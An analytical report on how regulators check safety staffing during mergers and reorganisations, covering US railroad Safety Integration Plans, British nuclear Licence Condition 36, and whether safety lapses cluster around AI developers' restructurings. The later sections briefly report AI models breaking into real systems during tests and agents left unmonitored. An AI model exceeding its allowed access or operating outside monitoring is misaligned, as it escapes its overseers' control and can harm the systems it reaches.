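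Train dispatchers at a centre in Omaha, Nebraska, had too much to do. Seven of the 43 dispatching positions, or 16%, accounted for 52% of the rule violations there between January and August. Some of the dispatchers' supervisors did not know the territory they oversaw. Union Pacific's own auditors checked 15 of the written orders that let trains use a stretch of track and noted one problem. FRA inspectors checked six of the same orders and noted more than twenty.

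Supervisors were too busy to watch train crews work, and some recorded safety tests they had never carried out. After the runaway at Fort Worth, Union Pacific ordered staff to secure parked locomotives. Inspectors later found 19 switching locomotives that were not properly secured at one Houston yard. Workshop staff and their managers had thought the order did not apply to them.

### Merger, traffic and retirements

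FRA linked only some of these problems to the merger. It judged that the different cultures of Union Pacific and Southern Pacific played a key role in the railroad's approach to safety. Senior managers wanted safe operations, but some field managers seemed to care more about moving trains, and employees were unsure which instruction to follow. FRA had seen other merged companies give less attention to safety too, as they concentrated on efficiency. It also reported "growing pains" since the mergers in the offices that assigned crews to trains. These offices were understaffed, and their poor decisions contributed to crew fatigue.

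FRA attributed the shortage of train crews to other causes. Retirements were unusually low in the first half of 1997 and rose sharply in the second, while traffic grew. A new engineer needed at least six months of training. Railroads had been shrinking for most of the previous 15 years, so they could usually rehire experienced people at short notice, but by 1997 the whole industry was hiring. A merger can also prompt people to retire, though FRA did not make that connection.

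FRA attributed the dispatching problems to overwork and poor training but did not tie either to the merger. In its summaries of the collisions, it did not blame the merger for any of them. Because the inspectors examined only one railroad, after it had merged, the audit cannot show how many of these faults existed before 1996 or how common they were on other railroads.

FRA later took a firmer view. In 1998 it blamed inadequate planning for safety problems after this merger and the one that created Burlington Northern Santa Fe, according to the Surface Transportation Board's *Regulations on Safety Integration Plans Governing Railroad Consolidations, Mergers, and Acquisitions* (2002). The audit is stronger evidence for that claim than for the claim that the merger caused the deaths. Traffic and retirements might have caused a crew shortage anyway, but a railroad that had compared its expected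 work with its staff beforehand would have been more likely to foresee it.

Much of the remedy was hiring more staff. Union Pacific hired 3,800 people in 1997, including 800 for train crews and 46 dispatchers, and it cut the workload at 11 dispatching positions. It also had its chief safety officer report directly to the president.

### What the rule requires

The Surface Transportation Board (STB) decides whether railroads may merge, and FRA regulates railroad safety. The two agencies issued joint rules in March 2002. FRA's part appears in eCFR's *Regulations on Safety Integration Plans Governing Railroad Consolidations, Mergers, and Acquisitions* (2002).

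The rule applies to Class I railroads, the largest category. It uses the STB's definition, including any later revisions. In 2002 that definition covered railroads with annual revenue above $250 million in 1991 dollars. A Class I railroad must file a plan when it merges with another Class I railroad, or with a medium-sized (Class II) railroad whose operations it will combine with its own. If the two will keep operating separately, they need a plan only if FRA asks for one.

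The railroad must send FRA its proposed plan no later than 60 days after it asks the STB to approve the merger. The plan covers twelve subjects, including corporate culture, training, operating rules, hazardous materials, dispatching, staffing and information systems. For each one, the railroad describes how the merging companies differ and how the combined company will operate. It then lists the steps for making the change, along with the staff, money and timetable for them.

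Some of the requirements address failures that inspectors had found at Union Pacific. The training chapter must cover supervisors as well as the people they supervise. In the dispatching chapter, the railroad must explain how it decides how much work a dispatcher can handle. The railroad must also give current and proposed staff numbers for each job category where the merger will change people's duties, including the managers who oversee safety programmes. An equivalent plan for an AI developer would also need a staffing baseline like this.

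FRA then decides whether the plan gives "a reasonable assurance of safety at every step of the transaction". It considers whether the plan is thorough, complete and clear, and whether it describes a logical and workable transition. The test therefore covers the transition as well as the final structure, as HSE recommends for British chemical plants. If FRA has objections, the railroad must work with the agency until they are resolved.

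FRA also sends its findings to the STB's environmental staff, who include them in the documents the public can comment on. The STB then makes its own decision on the merger. If it approves the merger and adopts the plan, it makes compliance a condition of approval. FRA's approval of the plan likewise depends on the railroad carrying out everything in it. FRA can impose a separate civil penalty for each day of a violation.

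The railroad can amend the plan if it explains the need in writing. An amendment takes effect after 30 days unless FRA approves or rejects it sooner, so the wording appears to allow a change without a response from FRA. FRA can also request amendments.

FRA reports progress to the STB for up to five years. The reports can end earlier if the STB sets a shorter period or FRA finds that the integration is complete. But the railroad must follow the plan until it has fully combined the two operations, even if that takes longer than five years.

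FRA cannot veto the merger itself, as both agencies stated in writing when they issued the rules. However, it can require a merged railroad to operate under an FRA-approved plan, which gives it considerable influence over how quickly the companies combine. The plan becomes binding only after the STB approves the merger, so it does not protect against resignations or postponed hiring during the review, which can last more than a year.

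### Objections to the rule

Guilford Transportation Industries, a railroad company, argued that the rule was unnecessary. It said that existing safety regulations applied to merged railroads and that FRA had no expertise in mergers. Guilford also thought railroads could regulate themselves, because unsafe operations cost them money.

FRA answered that combining two large railroads creates hazards that no existing regulation covered, and that it had inspectors with experience in every main area of railroad work. Union Pacific's record also weakens the argument about financial incentives. FRA found the company's safety problems "inextricably linked" with its delays to customers' freight, which gave the company a strong commercial reason to fix both. It still ran short of crews and dispatchers.

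The Association of American Railroads objected that FRA's power to approve plans intruded on the STB's exclusive authority over mergers. FRA replied that it would regulate how a railroad carried out a merger, while the STB would decide whether to allow it. A federal appeals court had already endorsed this division in 2001.

The association had more success with its objections to the rule's scope. The 1998 proposal would have covered many smaller mergers, passenger railroads and some new services. Two unions supported the broad scope, and the dispatchers' union wanted regulators to examine changes such as staff cuts and new traffic patterns. But the agencies agreed with the critics that only very large and complex mergers were dangerous enough to justify a plan. Two Class II railroads can therefore merge without a safety plan, even if they cut their dispatching staff by half.

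### Conrail, where regulators tried the plans first

Regulators had tried requiring safety plans before they wrote the rule. In June 1997, as the Union Pacific collisions began, Norfolk Southern and CSX applied to buy Conrail, a large railroad in the Northeast, and divide it between them. That November the STB ordered both buyers to write safety plans within 30 days. FRA gave them a list of 13 subjects to cover and judged the plans sufficient. The STB approved the purchase in July 1998, and the buyers divided Conrail's operations on 1 June 1999.

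The Federal Railroad Administration (2000) called the railroads' overall safety record in the first seven months after the division "excellent". Reportable train accidents at both buyers had fallen to their lowest level in three years. CSX had no employee deaths in 1999, which FRA described as unprecedented for a railroad of its size. Norfolk Southern had one death on its new lines, and FRA had not determined whether it was related to the takeover.

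Conrail itself did worse just before the division, when five accidents in early 1999 killed four people. FRA's team found no direct causal link to the takeover. But the deaths happened during the transition, and an evaluation that began on 1 June would miss them.

The most serious failures after the division involved information. Norfolk Southern and CSX had trouble moving Conrail's records into their own computer systems, and trains carried hazardous materials without proper documents. Some crews did not know where in the train the dangerous cars were. FRA found the problem so "egregious" that it called the railroads to a special meeting in November. FRA concluded that the buyers had often tested the new systems on too little data to judge their accuracy.

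Several near-collisions also occurred, and inspectors recorded more defects in the first four months. Many employees on Norfolk Southern's new lines had gone months without a day off other than sick leave. Union Pacific had similar problems two years earlier, but this time they did not lead to a series of fatal collisions.

The 13 subjects included hazardous materials and information systems, so the railroads failed at something their well-organised plans covered. By December 1999 they had completed most of the items in their plans or turned them into continuing programmes, but inspectors were still finding errors in the documents. Completing the items was therefore a poor measure of whether the new systems worked.

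FRA had asked the railroads for figures on train and yard performance before the division but never received them, so it had to rely largely on legally required accident reports and weekly service data. Norfolk Southern's accident rate rose partly because it had taken over Conrail lines where accidents were more common. To account for this, FRA also combined the figures for the three railroads, and the combined figures were better than in 1998.

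FRA thought the takeover had probably made the roads more dangerous by shifting freight to trucks, which have more accidents than trains for each ton they carry. Norfolk Southern estimated that it lost 69,000 carloads to trucks in the first three months, which FRA put at about 175,000 truckloads.

It is harder to establish whether the plans prevented deaths. Union Pacific merged without a plan and had eleven deaths in eight months, while the Conrail buyers had plans and a good accident record. But these are only two cases, and they differed in other ways. FRA assigned 43 inspectors and monitors to the Conrail takeover, and the buyers had already seen what happened at Union Pacific. Accident rates were also already lower than in 1995, so some of the improvement may have started before anyone wrote a plan.

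In 2000 the chief executives of both buyers told the STB that they had run into operating and safety difficulties despite their plans. FRA used this testimony to argue that large mergers need careful planning, but the testimony also shows how much a plan can miss. The 2002 rule requires railroads to explain how they will prevent errors in hazardous materials records. It does not expressly require the performance figures that FRA failed to get, although FRA can demand additional information to support a plan.

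### The Union Pacific–Norfolk Southern plan

Union Pacific, whose 32,880 route miles cover the West, now wants to take over Norfolk Southern, whose 19,200 cover the East. The merger would create the first single railroad across the United States. The two companies filed their *Safety Integration Plan* (2026) on 30 April, and it runs to about 170 pages before its appendices.

Most chapters describe current practice at each railroad and then give an integration plan, which is usually much shorter. About 14 of the 16 pages on corporate culture describe the two existing cultures, and seven of the eight pages on signal systems describe the existing systems. The rule requires this detailed account of the differences, but few pages cover the transition.

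The railroads expect the integration to take three years from the day Union Pacific gains control. An appendix lists the major workstreams with estimated resources and start and completion dates. In most areas, the railroads plan to keep both systems running, review them, and then adopt Union Pacific's version with some improvements from Norfolk Southern.

| Subject | What the rule asks for | What the railroads propose |
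|---|---|---|
| Training | Courses for eight groups of staff, including supervisors | Separate programmes until a single one, based on Union Pacific's, is ready |
| Dispatching | The future system, the move to it and the way the railroad sets workloads | Separate centres at first, and a review of the rules before any change of system |
| Staffing | Current and proposed numbers by job category | About 2,400 new posts in three years and a net gain of more than 1,200 |
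| Information systems | Smooth exchange of data on trains, dispatching and hazardous materials | Separate systems on the first day, then access to each other's data, then integration in phases |

The staffing numbers are the easiest commitments to check, because a regulator can count the posts three years after the merger and compare them with the plan's staffing table. Other commitments are much looser, and many begin with "Applicants anticipate" or "Applicants expect". For signals, the railroads expect to develop an integration plan later, with milestones and checkpoints. The rule calls for specific steps and a timetable "targeted in specific terms", and a promise to write another plan does little to meet that requirement.

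The railroads can reasonably argue that two companies that do not yet operate together cannot settle every detail, and that keeping an old system until its replacement works is safer than switching on a fixed date. But they will then make many of the important decisions after FRA has approved the plan, so how closely FRA examines the later amendments may matter more than the first approval.

Union Pacific's main dispatching centre is still the one in Omaha that FRA found overloaded in 1997. The railroads expect a limited effect on dispatching jobs as Norfolk Southern's dispatchers come to match Union Pacific's productivity. The higher productivity could be safe if better software does more of the routine work, but the overload could return if each dispatcher simply handles more trains.

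The table also shows no change in the number of managers who oversee safety programmes (40) or field managers for hazardous materials (17). The lack of cuts is reassuring, but these managers will have to help combine two sets of rules and training programmes while doing their normal work, and the headcount does not show whether they will have time. If the new posts depend on traffic growth, they are uncertain too, because in May the STB found the railroads' market share projections and their estimates of freight won from competitors unclear or underdeveloped.

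Norfolk Southern strengthened its safety systems after one of its trains derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023. Because the combined railroad will mostly use Union Pacific's programmes, some of those newer protections could disappear. The railroads promise to keep "appropriate best practices" from Norfolk Southern, but they do not name these practices in the plan's summary.

The railroads do not expect the merger to harm safety, partly because their networks meet end to end and barely overlap. That should leave fewer duplicate lines and yards to close. The small overlap does less to reduce the risk from combining computer systems, which caused the worst trouble at Conrail. In their plan, the railroads promise "comprehensive testing and validation" of the new systems. After the problems at Conrail, FRA recommended testing on fuller data in conditions close to live operation, and it could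 hold these railroads to that standard.

### Where the case stands

The merger is still under review. The Surface Transportation Board (STB) found the first application, from December 2025, incomplete. It accepted a revised one in May 2026 but put the case on hold until the railroads supplied more information (*STB Accepts UP-NS Merger Application for Consideration*, 2026). It also ordered a full environmental impact statement and waived the usual draft. The public normally sees FRA's findings on a safety plan with the draft, so it is unclear when people will be able to comment on them.

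After several unions filed a motion in July, the Surface Transportation Board ordered the railroads to publish data on how the merger would affect employees (*STB Orders UP-NS Merger Applicants to Make Employee Data Public*, 2026). In September, Union Pacific (2026) announced a jobs-for-life agreement with one union, SMART-MD. Job guarantees may keep more employees from leaving during the long wait for a decision, when the safety plan is not yet binding.

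The review resumed on 18 August under a timetable in the Surface Transportation Board (STB)'s *STB Adopts Procedural Schedule for Consideration of UP-NS Merger* (2026). In September the STB refused requests to reject the merger without a full review (Progressive Railroading, *STB denies motions seeking summary denial of UP-NS merger*). The main deadline for comments was 18 November. Two days later, *Ya Gotta Read All The Comments* (Mathews, 2026) reported more than 130 new filings.

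Preliminary comments from the Justice Department and the Transportation Department, which includes FRA, were due on 3 December, according to Union Pacific's *Timeline Set for UP-NS Merger Decision* (2026). The railroads and other parties have until 16 February 2027 to respond, and the STB will hold a public hearing after 29 March. Railfan & Railroad's *STB Sets Timeline For Merger Review* reported that the STB would issue a final decision in the second half of 2027 at the earliest. If the STB approves the merger then, the three-year integration would last until at least the second half of 2030.

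## British nuclear sites: staffing changes assessed before they are made

Licence Condition 36, part of every British nuclear site licence, requires the operator to control any change to its organisation that may affect safety, even a small cut to one team. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) enforces the condition and can order an operator to halt a reorganisation. In the United States, by contrast, only large railroad mergers need a Safety Integration Plan.

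### What the condition requires

ONR's *LC 36*, a guide for inspectors, reproduces the condition in full. An operator must provide and maintain enough money and people to run the site safely. It must also have adequate arrangements to control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety. Those arrangements must grade changes by their safety significance and require a written safety justification for each one. ONR can insist on approving the arrangements, and the operator then needs its approval to alter them. If ONR orders the operator to halt a change, the operator cannot resume it without ONR's consent.

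The duty falls on the company that holds the licence, so it extends to headquarters and the board. Inspectors do not routinely examine a company's finances, but they watch for indirect signs that it is underfunding safety, such as lasting staff shortages or late maintenance.

Tait and Whitehead consider nuclear power the only British high-hazard industry with a strict legal framework for organisational change. But they also report that main-line railway operators must apply a European risk assessment method to significant organisational changes, which suggests that the two industries differ less than they claim. Railway operators still use expert judgement to decide which changes are significant, while ONR expects nuclear operators to assume that every change could affect safety until they can show otherwise.

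### Where the condition came from

The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, ONR's predecessor, added the condition to all site licences in August 1999. Eleven months earlier it had published a critical audit of Dounreay, a nuclear site on the north coast of Scotland. The audit made 143 recommendations, and two years later the operator had fully dealt with only nine, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

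The timing suggests that Dounreay may have influenced the condition, but the chief inspector, Laurence Williams, gave a broader explanation. He told a parliamentary committee that the whole industry had spent years outsourcing work and cutting staff, and that the new condition would help his inspectors control such changes. Nuclear Engineering International's report of his evidence does not mention Dounreay. According to the environmental news site edie, Williams also told the committee that staff cuts, outsourcing and an overcomplicated management structure at the state-owned fuel company BNFL had created the atmosphere in which workers falsified safety data on fuel pellets.

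The best-documented case from those years is British Energy, which the government privatised in 1996. The company soon announced about 1,460 job cuts and told The Independent that there was no question of compromising safety. A minister passed on a similar assurance to Parliament that November (Hansard, 1996). By January 2000 the company had cut just over 1,000 jobs (Hansard, 2000).

Inspectors looked at the cuts in 1997 and early 1998. They found the company's procedures for managing change generally acceptable, but questioned how it was applying them to teams that were already understaffed. A full audit followed between March and May 1999. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (2000), an American anti-nuclear group, later sent the final report to the US nuclear regulator because British Energy part-owned a company that was trying to take over an American reactor.

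British Energy ran its reactors through two licensed subsidiaries, the former Nuclear Electric and the former Scottish Nuclear. Both had planned staff cuts assuming they would have less work after privatisation. At the former Nuclear Electric, the work did not shrink as expected, so the company used contractors, including some people it had just let go. Supervising them gave the remaining staff more to do. The subsidiary had no formal process for working out the minimum skills it needed, and it came to depend on a single expert in each of several key areas.

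Both subsidiaries had procedures for managing change but had weakened them in practice. For example, a requirement to train a replacement before someone left could become a promise to "provide training", with no deadline. Managers sometimes signed the justification after the person had left. Some staff were working a lot of overtime, and the records understated it.

The inspectorate told British Energy to stop cutting staff until it could show that its workload forecasts were reliable and that its procedures would protect safety. The inspectors did not think the operating reactors were in immediate danger, but they acted early. "We cannot afford to wait until it is too late," the inspectorate said in a statement carried by Nuclear Engineering International.

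The audit teams finished their visits about three months before the new condition took effect, so the British Energy case may also have influenced it. Williams linked the condition to pressures across the industry, so neither case fully explains it.

### The staffing baseline

The procedure is based on the way companies control changes to equipment, as is HSE's method for chemical plants. The IAEA's *Managing Change in the Nuclear Industry* (INSAG-18, 2003), written for company boards and senior regulators, recommended similar controls for organisational changes.

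To judge a proposed change, an operator needs a staffing baseline, a record of its current organisation that the industry calls the nuclear baseline. ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025) distinguishes posts, which are positions on an organisation chart, from roles, which are specific responsibilities. An engineer in one post may have three roles, such as writing safety documents, supervising a contractor and joining the emergency team, and abolishing the post affects all three.

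The baseline covers everyone whose work could affect nuclear safety, from directors to control room staff and maintenance workers, including people at headquarters. The operator must explain why its staffing numbers are adequate, not just list its current staff. It must also show that people have time for all their roles, after allowing for leave, training and sickness, and that nobody both runs an activity and oversees it. An absence of more than four weeks calls for a formal risk assessment.

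A site can have weaknesses in its staffing even when every post is filled. *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), a Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum guide that ONR helped to develop, includes a sample table of such weaknesses. One entry is a safety manager who is about to retire, with no plan for a successor. The table marks the post as needing action, although it is not yet vacant.

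### Grading a proposed change

The operator grades each proposed change by the harm it could do if managers planned or executed it badly. ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) gives four categories as an example, but operators can design their own.

| Category | Possible loss of safety | Examples | ONR's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major, with effects on and off the site | Sale or merger of the operator; a change involving several sites | Must agree before the change goes ahead |
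| 2 | Significant, across much of a site | A large cut to a safety team; new shift patterns | Receives at least 20 working days' notice and can hold the change for review |
| 3 | Minor, in one plant or department | A small cut to a team | Can inspect the register of changes and hold one for review |
| 4 | Negligible or none | Moving staff after a project ends | Same as for category 3 |

Planned precautions do not count towards a proposal's grade. Otherwise an operator could earn a lower grade by promising training and then fail to keep the promise, as British Energy did. Someone independent must check the grade, and borderline proposals get the higher one. Replacing someone with an equally qualified person does not normally need this procedure.

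ONR's right to agree to a category 1 change comes from the operator's arrangements, and ONR acknowledges that such powers have no formal legal basis of their own. The licence itself gives ONR the power to halt a change, which it expects to use rarely.

### Assessment, approval and review

For a significant change, the operator consults affected staff and assesses the risks of both the new structure and the transition to it, as HSE also recommends. Some operators hold a structured workshop with an independent chair, using a method that engineers developed to find hazards in complex equipment.

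The assessment lists actions managers must complete before the change starts, such as training a successor. A qualified person who is not involved in the change then challenges the proposal. Category 1 and 2 proposals may also go to the operator's nuclear safety committee, which often has outside members, and the board or senior executives oversee the change.

The operator can introduce the change in stages, separated by hold points where managers must show that the last stage worked before they begin the next. A new team may first shadow the old one. Managers also track early signs of trouble. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Managing and Regulating Organisational Change in Nuclear Installations* (2004) suggests measuring how often maintenance is right first time and how many comments reviewers make on safety documents. Where a failure could do serious harm, ONR wants the operator to remain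 able to reverse the change for a while.

Afterwards the operator updates the baseline and checks whether the change worked as intended. Some operators review a change within six months of completing it and ask staff how it has affected their workload.

### Merging two safety departments

Suppose an operator has two sites, each with a department that reviews safety documents. One department has 14 reviewers and the other has 10. Managers want to merge them into one department of 20 and expect this to save 4,000 hours of duplicated work a year. After leave, training and sickness, each reviewer has 1,440 hours a year for reviews.

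| Situation (invented figures) | Reviewers | Hours available | Hours of work | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the merger | 24 | 34,560 | 31,000 | 3,560 spare |
| Merger saves 4,000 hours | 20 | 28,800 | 27,000 | 1,800 spare |
| Merger saves 2,000 hours | 20 | 28,800 | 29,000 | 200 short |
| Merger saves nothing | 20 | 28,800 | 31,000 | 2,200 short |

The proposal involves two sites, so it belongs in category 1 under ONR's illustrative scheme even though it would cut only four posts. ONR must agree to it. The plan also depends on a forecast of the hours saved, because the merged department will be short of staff time unless the merger saves at least 2,200 hours.

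The assessment then compares the proposal with the baseline. It finds that one of the four people due to leave is the operator's only specialist in preventing accidental nuclear chain reactions. Another is on the emergency rota at the smaller site. The managers therefore decide to merge the departments but keep all 24 reviewers for the first six months. No one leaves until the department has passed a hold point at the end of that period.

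Several findings could stop the cuts at that point. The department might have saved only 1,000 hours in six months, a rate of 2,000 a year. The specialist's successor might not have qualified, or overdue reviews might have risen from 10 to 40. Reviewers might not know which of them now handles urgent requests from the smaller site. The managers would then have to keep the staff, reduce the work or change the plan. If they made the cuts anyway, ONR could order them to stop.

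British Energy proposed a similar merger in 1998, planning to combine the technical teams of its two subsidiaries on 1 January 1999. The inspectorate let the company merge the boards and some functions with little bearing on safety, but delayed the merger of the technical teams until after the audit. The auditors then found that few people below senior level knew what extra duties they might have. Most work programmes allowed no time for the demands of the merger, including travel between offices in Gloucester and East Kilbride. The inspectorate wanted proof that the subsidiaries were ready before it would agree to the change.

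### Intelligent customers

British Energy wanted to keep two separate licences after the merger, so staff of one subsidiary would have advised on the other's reactors. This was another problem, because the inspectorate expected each licence holder to control its own operations and to be an "intelligent customer".

An intelligent customer has enough in-house skill to know what work it needs, specify it, supervise it and judge the result. For example, a nuclear operator can pay a contractor to analyse whether a pipe will survive an earthquake, but it needs an employee who can spot a wrong assumption in the analysis. The auditors found that the former Scottish Nuclear's own staff lacked the expertise to make every safety decision. They thought the simplest answer was for British Energy to merge its two subsidiaries into one licence holder, but the company considered this commercially unattractive.

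Contractors can belong to the baseline if they work as part of the operator's organisation, with its training and supervision. The operator must record which roles they hold, so that it knows what it would lose if a contract ended. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency advises operators to show, before they outsource safety work, how their remaining staff will find time to manage the contractor. British Energy had not allowed enough staff time for this.

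AI developers can have the same weakness. In Anthropic's 2026 testing incidents, an outside partner misconfigured the test environment, and Anthropic did not discover this until its models had broken into real systems. An intelligent customer would have had someone able to check the partner's work beforehand.

### Very large changes and many small ones

Some reorganisations are too large or uncertain for a single assessment. For example, an operator may plan to restructure every site over three years without knowing exactly what the third year will involve. In such cases, the operator writes an overarching proposal that sets out the whole change, the order of the steps and the combined risks. This proposal does not authorise any part of the change. Each step has its own assessment and grade, and if the operator has put the whole change in category 1, it must justify giving any part a lower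 grade.

The overall assessment is meant to catch conflicts between the parts. A maintenance manager might agree to lose two inspectors because the engineering department can lend some, while the engineering manager plans to cut the inspectors who would be lent.

An operator can also avoid scrutiny by splitting a large change into small ones, which the industry calls "salami slicing". A safety department of 30 that loses two people in each of five reorganisations shrinks by a third, although each cut looks minor. Inspectors therefore check the register for linked changes that should have had one assessment and a higher grade. ONR also expects operators to review the cumulative effect of their changes, and some operators send their nuclear safety committees a regular summary.

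These checks work only if the register is complete. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum reports that operators still assess many changes after making them, because senior managers do not understand the procedure or their part in it. The auditors found the same fault at British Energy in 1999. The condition has therefore not stopped late assessments, although a late assessment at least leaves a record that inspectors can find.

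Resignations are harder to control because the operator does not plan them. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency notes that a formal change procedure covers only planned changes, and that operators need other arrangements for sudden departures. If ten specialists resign in a month, the baseline shows which roles are empty, but the operator still has to find replacements.

### Cost and paperwork

The procedure takes time from the same experts it is meant to protect from overwork. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency warned that a regulator that examined every proposal would create a great deal of unproductive work and disrupt the operator's management. Waiting for a decision also prolongs uncertainty for staff who may lose their jobs.

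Grading is meant to limit this burden. A line manager can approve a trivial change without a committee once someone has independently checked its grade. The minimum notice for a category 2 change is about four weeks, a modest delay for a reorganisation that may last a year. Category 1 changes can take longer because the operator must wait for ONR to finish its assessment. ONR therefore advises operators to discuss large changes early, and expects to hear about planned redundancies before any legally required staff consultation begins.

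The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum observes that senior managers often want changes made fast and sometimes set unrealistic deadlines. Haste can lead to poor design, but very slow changes can also add to stress and workload. A thorough assessment could make a reorganisation less safe if it left people unsure of their duties for an extra year.

A regulator's agreement may also weaken the operator's sense of responsibility. A board that has ONR's approval for a merger might partly blame ONR for later problems. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency advises regulators to define what a sound procedure must contain and leave the details of each change to the operator. Britain largely follows this approach, although ONR still decides on the most serious changes.

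It is hard to tell how many accidents the condition has prevented, because the inspectorate added it to every site licence in the same month, leaving no similar British sites without it for comparison. The case for it, like the case for HSE's guidance, is based on past failures.

### Enforcement in practice

British Energy began its cuts before the condition existed, but the follow-up continued under it. Williams later said the company had made good progress, though more slowly than he would have liked. He would not allow further cuts to safety-related staff until it had dealt satisfactorily with the audit's findings. Nuclear Engineering International's *The strategy of closure* reported that he did not expect the company to complete all 103 recommendations much before the end of 2002, more than three years after the audit.

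The regulator could therefore delay a private company's savings plan for years while its reactors kept running. But by the time the inspectors intervened, specialists had already left, and British Energy could not easily replace them. The checks in 1997 and 1998 had found the procedures broadly sound on paper, and inspectors learned how managers were using them only by interviewing a wide range of staff.

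Inspectors now sometimes visit at an earlier stage. In May 2024 they went to Dounreay, which had recently begun a reorganisation called "Fit For the Future". According to ONR's *Dounreay* (2024), they wanted to know whether the changes were affecting safety and what the site was doing to improve its working culture, as it had promised ONR. Managers could still alter the programme at that stage if the inspectors found a problem.

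## Do safety lapses cluster around restructurings at AI developers?

Large railroads that merge and British nuclear operators that reorganise must first record their safety staffing, so a regulator can check what is left afterwards. Frontier AI developers publish no such record, so outsiders rely on press reports, resignation letters and the companies' own disclosures. The idea that safety lapses cluster around restructurings also combines three claims that need different evidence: safety staff leave, release reviews weaken, and incidents follow.

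### The AI cases side by side

The last column rates how strongly each case suggests that the restructuring itself harmed safety work.

| Company | Restructuring | Date | Safety departures | Documented lapses | What came first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Superalignment closed | May 2024 | Both leaders; about 14 of 30 long-term safety staff by August | Computing power withheld; GPT-4o tests cut to a week | Lapses and resignations | Weak |
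| OpenAI | AGI Readiness closed | October 2024 | Its leader | None known | Resignation | Weak |
| OpenAI | Conversion | September 2024 to October 2025 | Head of model policy research, soon after | Late and missing system cards | First reports of the plan | Weak |
| OpenAI | Mission Alignment closed | February 2026 | Its leader, five months later | None known | Restructuring | Weak |
| OpenAI | Safety placed under research | July 2026 | Head of safety systems | Missed warning before the Hugging Face break-in | Missed warning | Weak |
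| OpenAI | Preparedness divided by subject (closure disputed) | End of July 2026 | Head of ethics | None known | Restructuring | Weak |
| Twitter (now X) | Bought by Musk | October 2022 | A third of trust and safety staff | None tied to the cuts | Restructuring | Strong on staffing, weak on harm |
| xAI | Merger with X | March 2025 | One engineer, dismissed in September | Unreviewed prompt changes; late framework; no report for Grok 4 | First prompt change | Weak |
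| xAI | Bought by SpaceX | February 2026 | Three leads before, head of research and safety after | Sexualised images of real people | Images and three exits | Weak |
| Google | DeepMind and Brain merged | April 2023 | None known | Gemini 2.5 Pro report five weeks late | Restructuring, by two years | Weak |
| Google | New head of DeepMind | August 2026 | None known | None known | | Too early |
| Meta | Superintelligence Labs and risk review | June to October 2025 | More than 100 risk staff laid off | None shown, though software replaced many human reviews | Plan to automate | Moderate |
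| Anthropic | Share listing | June to November 2026 | Head of safeguards research, in February | Break-ins during tests; unmonitored agents | Resignation and earliest break-in | Weak |

In five of the 13 cases, at least one lapse came before the restructuring. In another six, no one has tied a documented lapse to the restructuring. In the remaining two, OpenAI's conversion and Google's merger, the lapses were late or missing safety reports, and the race to release models explains them at least as well as the restructuring does.

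Only Twitter and Meta clearly lost safety staff because of a restructuring, and in both cases the evidence came from the company itself. Those employees mostly moderated content or reviewed product features, so neither case shows what happens in a restructuring to a team that tests frontier models.

### Coincidence at a company that keeps reorganising

OpenAI reorganises so often that an event there is likely to fall near a reorganisation by chance. Wallstreetcn (2026), a Chinese financial news site, cited the Financial Times in reporting nearly five reorganisations between the start of 2026 and 15 August, or 227 days. If an investigator counts a departure as close to a reorganisation when it falls within 15 days on either side, each window lasts 30 days, and five windows cover up to 150 days, or 66% of the period. About two-thirds of departures could then fall inside a window even if people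 had left on random dates.

That figure is a maximum, because overlapping windows cover fewer days. Press reports give rough dates for four of the changes: the end of Mission Alignment in February, an executive reshuffle announced in a memo of 3 April (Tell, *OpenAI Leadership Earthquake*), and the two July changes to the safety teams. Windows around those dates cover about 111 days, or 49%. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* describes a possible fifth change, Altman's decision to stop overseeing the safety and security teams directly. That decision seems to have come at about the same time as the April reshuffle, so its window would add few days.

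When the windows around restructurings cover 66% of the days, a pattern that looks striking can easily be chance. If ten people left on random dates, there would be about a 10% chance that nine or more left inside the windows. At a company that reorganised only once in the same period, the single window would cover 13% of the days, and the chance of four or more of the ten leaving inside it would be only about 3%.

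The length of the window also matters. If each window extended 23 days either side of a reorganisation, five well-spaced windows would cover all 227 days, and every departure would count as close to a reorganisation.

These calculations treat each departure as independent, but colleagues often leave together. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that Tom Hurd, founder of the data company Zeki, described researchers leaving DeepMind to start companies and "bringing some of their friends with them". Departures can therefore cluster without any reorganisation.

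A short window can also miss real effects. According to Wallstreetcn, several OpenAI executives moved into new or vaguely defined posts before they left. Joshua Achiam lost his team in February and announced his departure in July. A 15-day window would link his exit to the July reorganisation but not to the February one that closed his team.

### How many people would have left anyway

A cluster of departures is significant only if more people left than usual. Public figures on ordinary turnover cover whole companies or broad groups of technical staff.

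| Company | Staff still there after two years | Engineers hired per engineer lost (SignalFire, 2025) | Research and engineering staff hired per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | 22 (2025) |
| Google | 78% (DeepMind) | 1.17 (all of Google) | About 2 (DeepMind, third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 | 3 (2025) |

The retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that used public LinkedIn profiles. They cover people who joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. SignalFire left out xAI because it was too new. The only figure for xAI is much cruder. All 11 of Musk's co-founders had left by April 2026, according to TensorFeed, an unsigned web page.

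SignalFire's hiring ratios, relayed by OODA Loop, and Zeki's, reported by Nolan, differ by a factor of eight for Anthropic. SignalFire's ratio was for engineers, while Zeki tracked 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies and excluded managers and executives. Both ratios depend on hiring as well as departures, so if two laboratories each lose ten people, but one hires 220 and the other hires 20, their ratios are 22 and 2.

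Zeki's figures for DeepMind allow a partial test. The laboratory was hiring about 12 people for each one it lost in the second quarter of 2023, when Google announced the merger with Brain, so there was no sudden exodus at that time. The ratio fell to about 2 over the next three years, which could be a slow effect of the merger. One former engineer told Nolan that people who thought they had joined a research laboratory "suddenly" had to build products for Google. But current and former staff also blamed rivals' pay offers, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to list.

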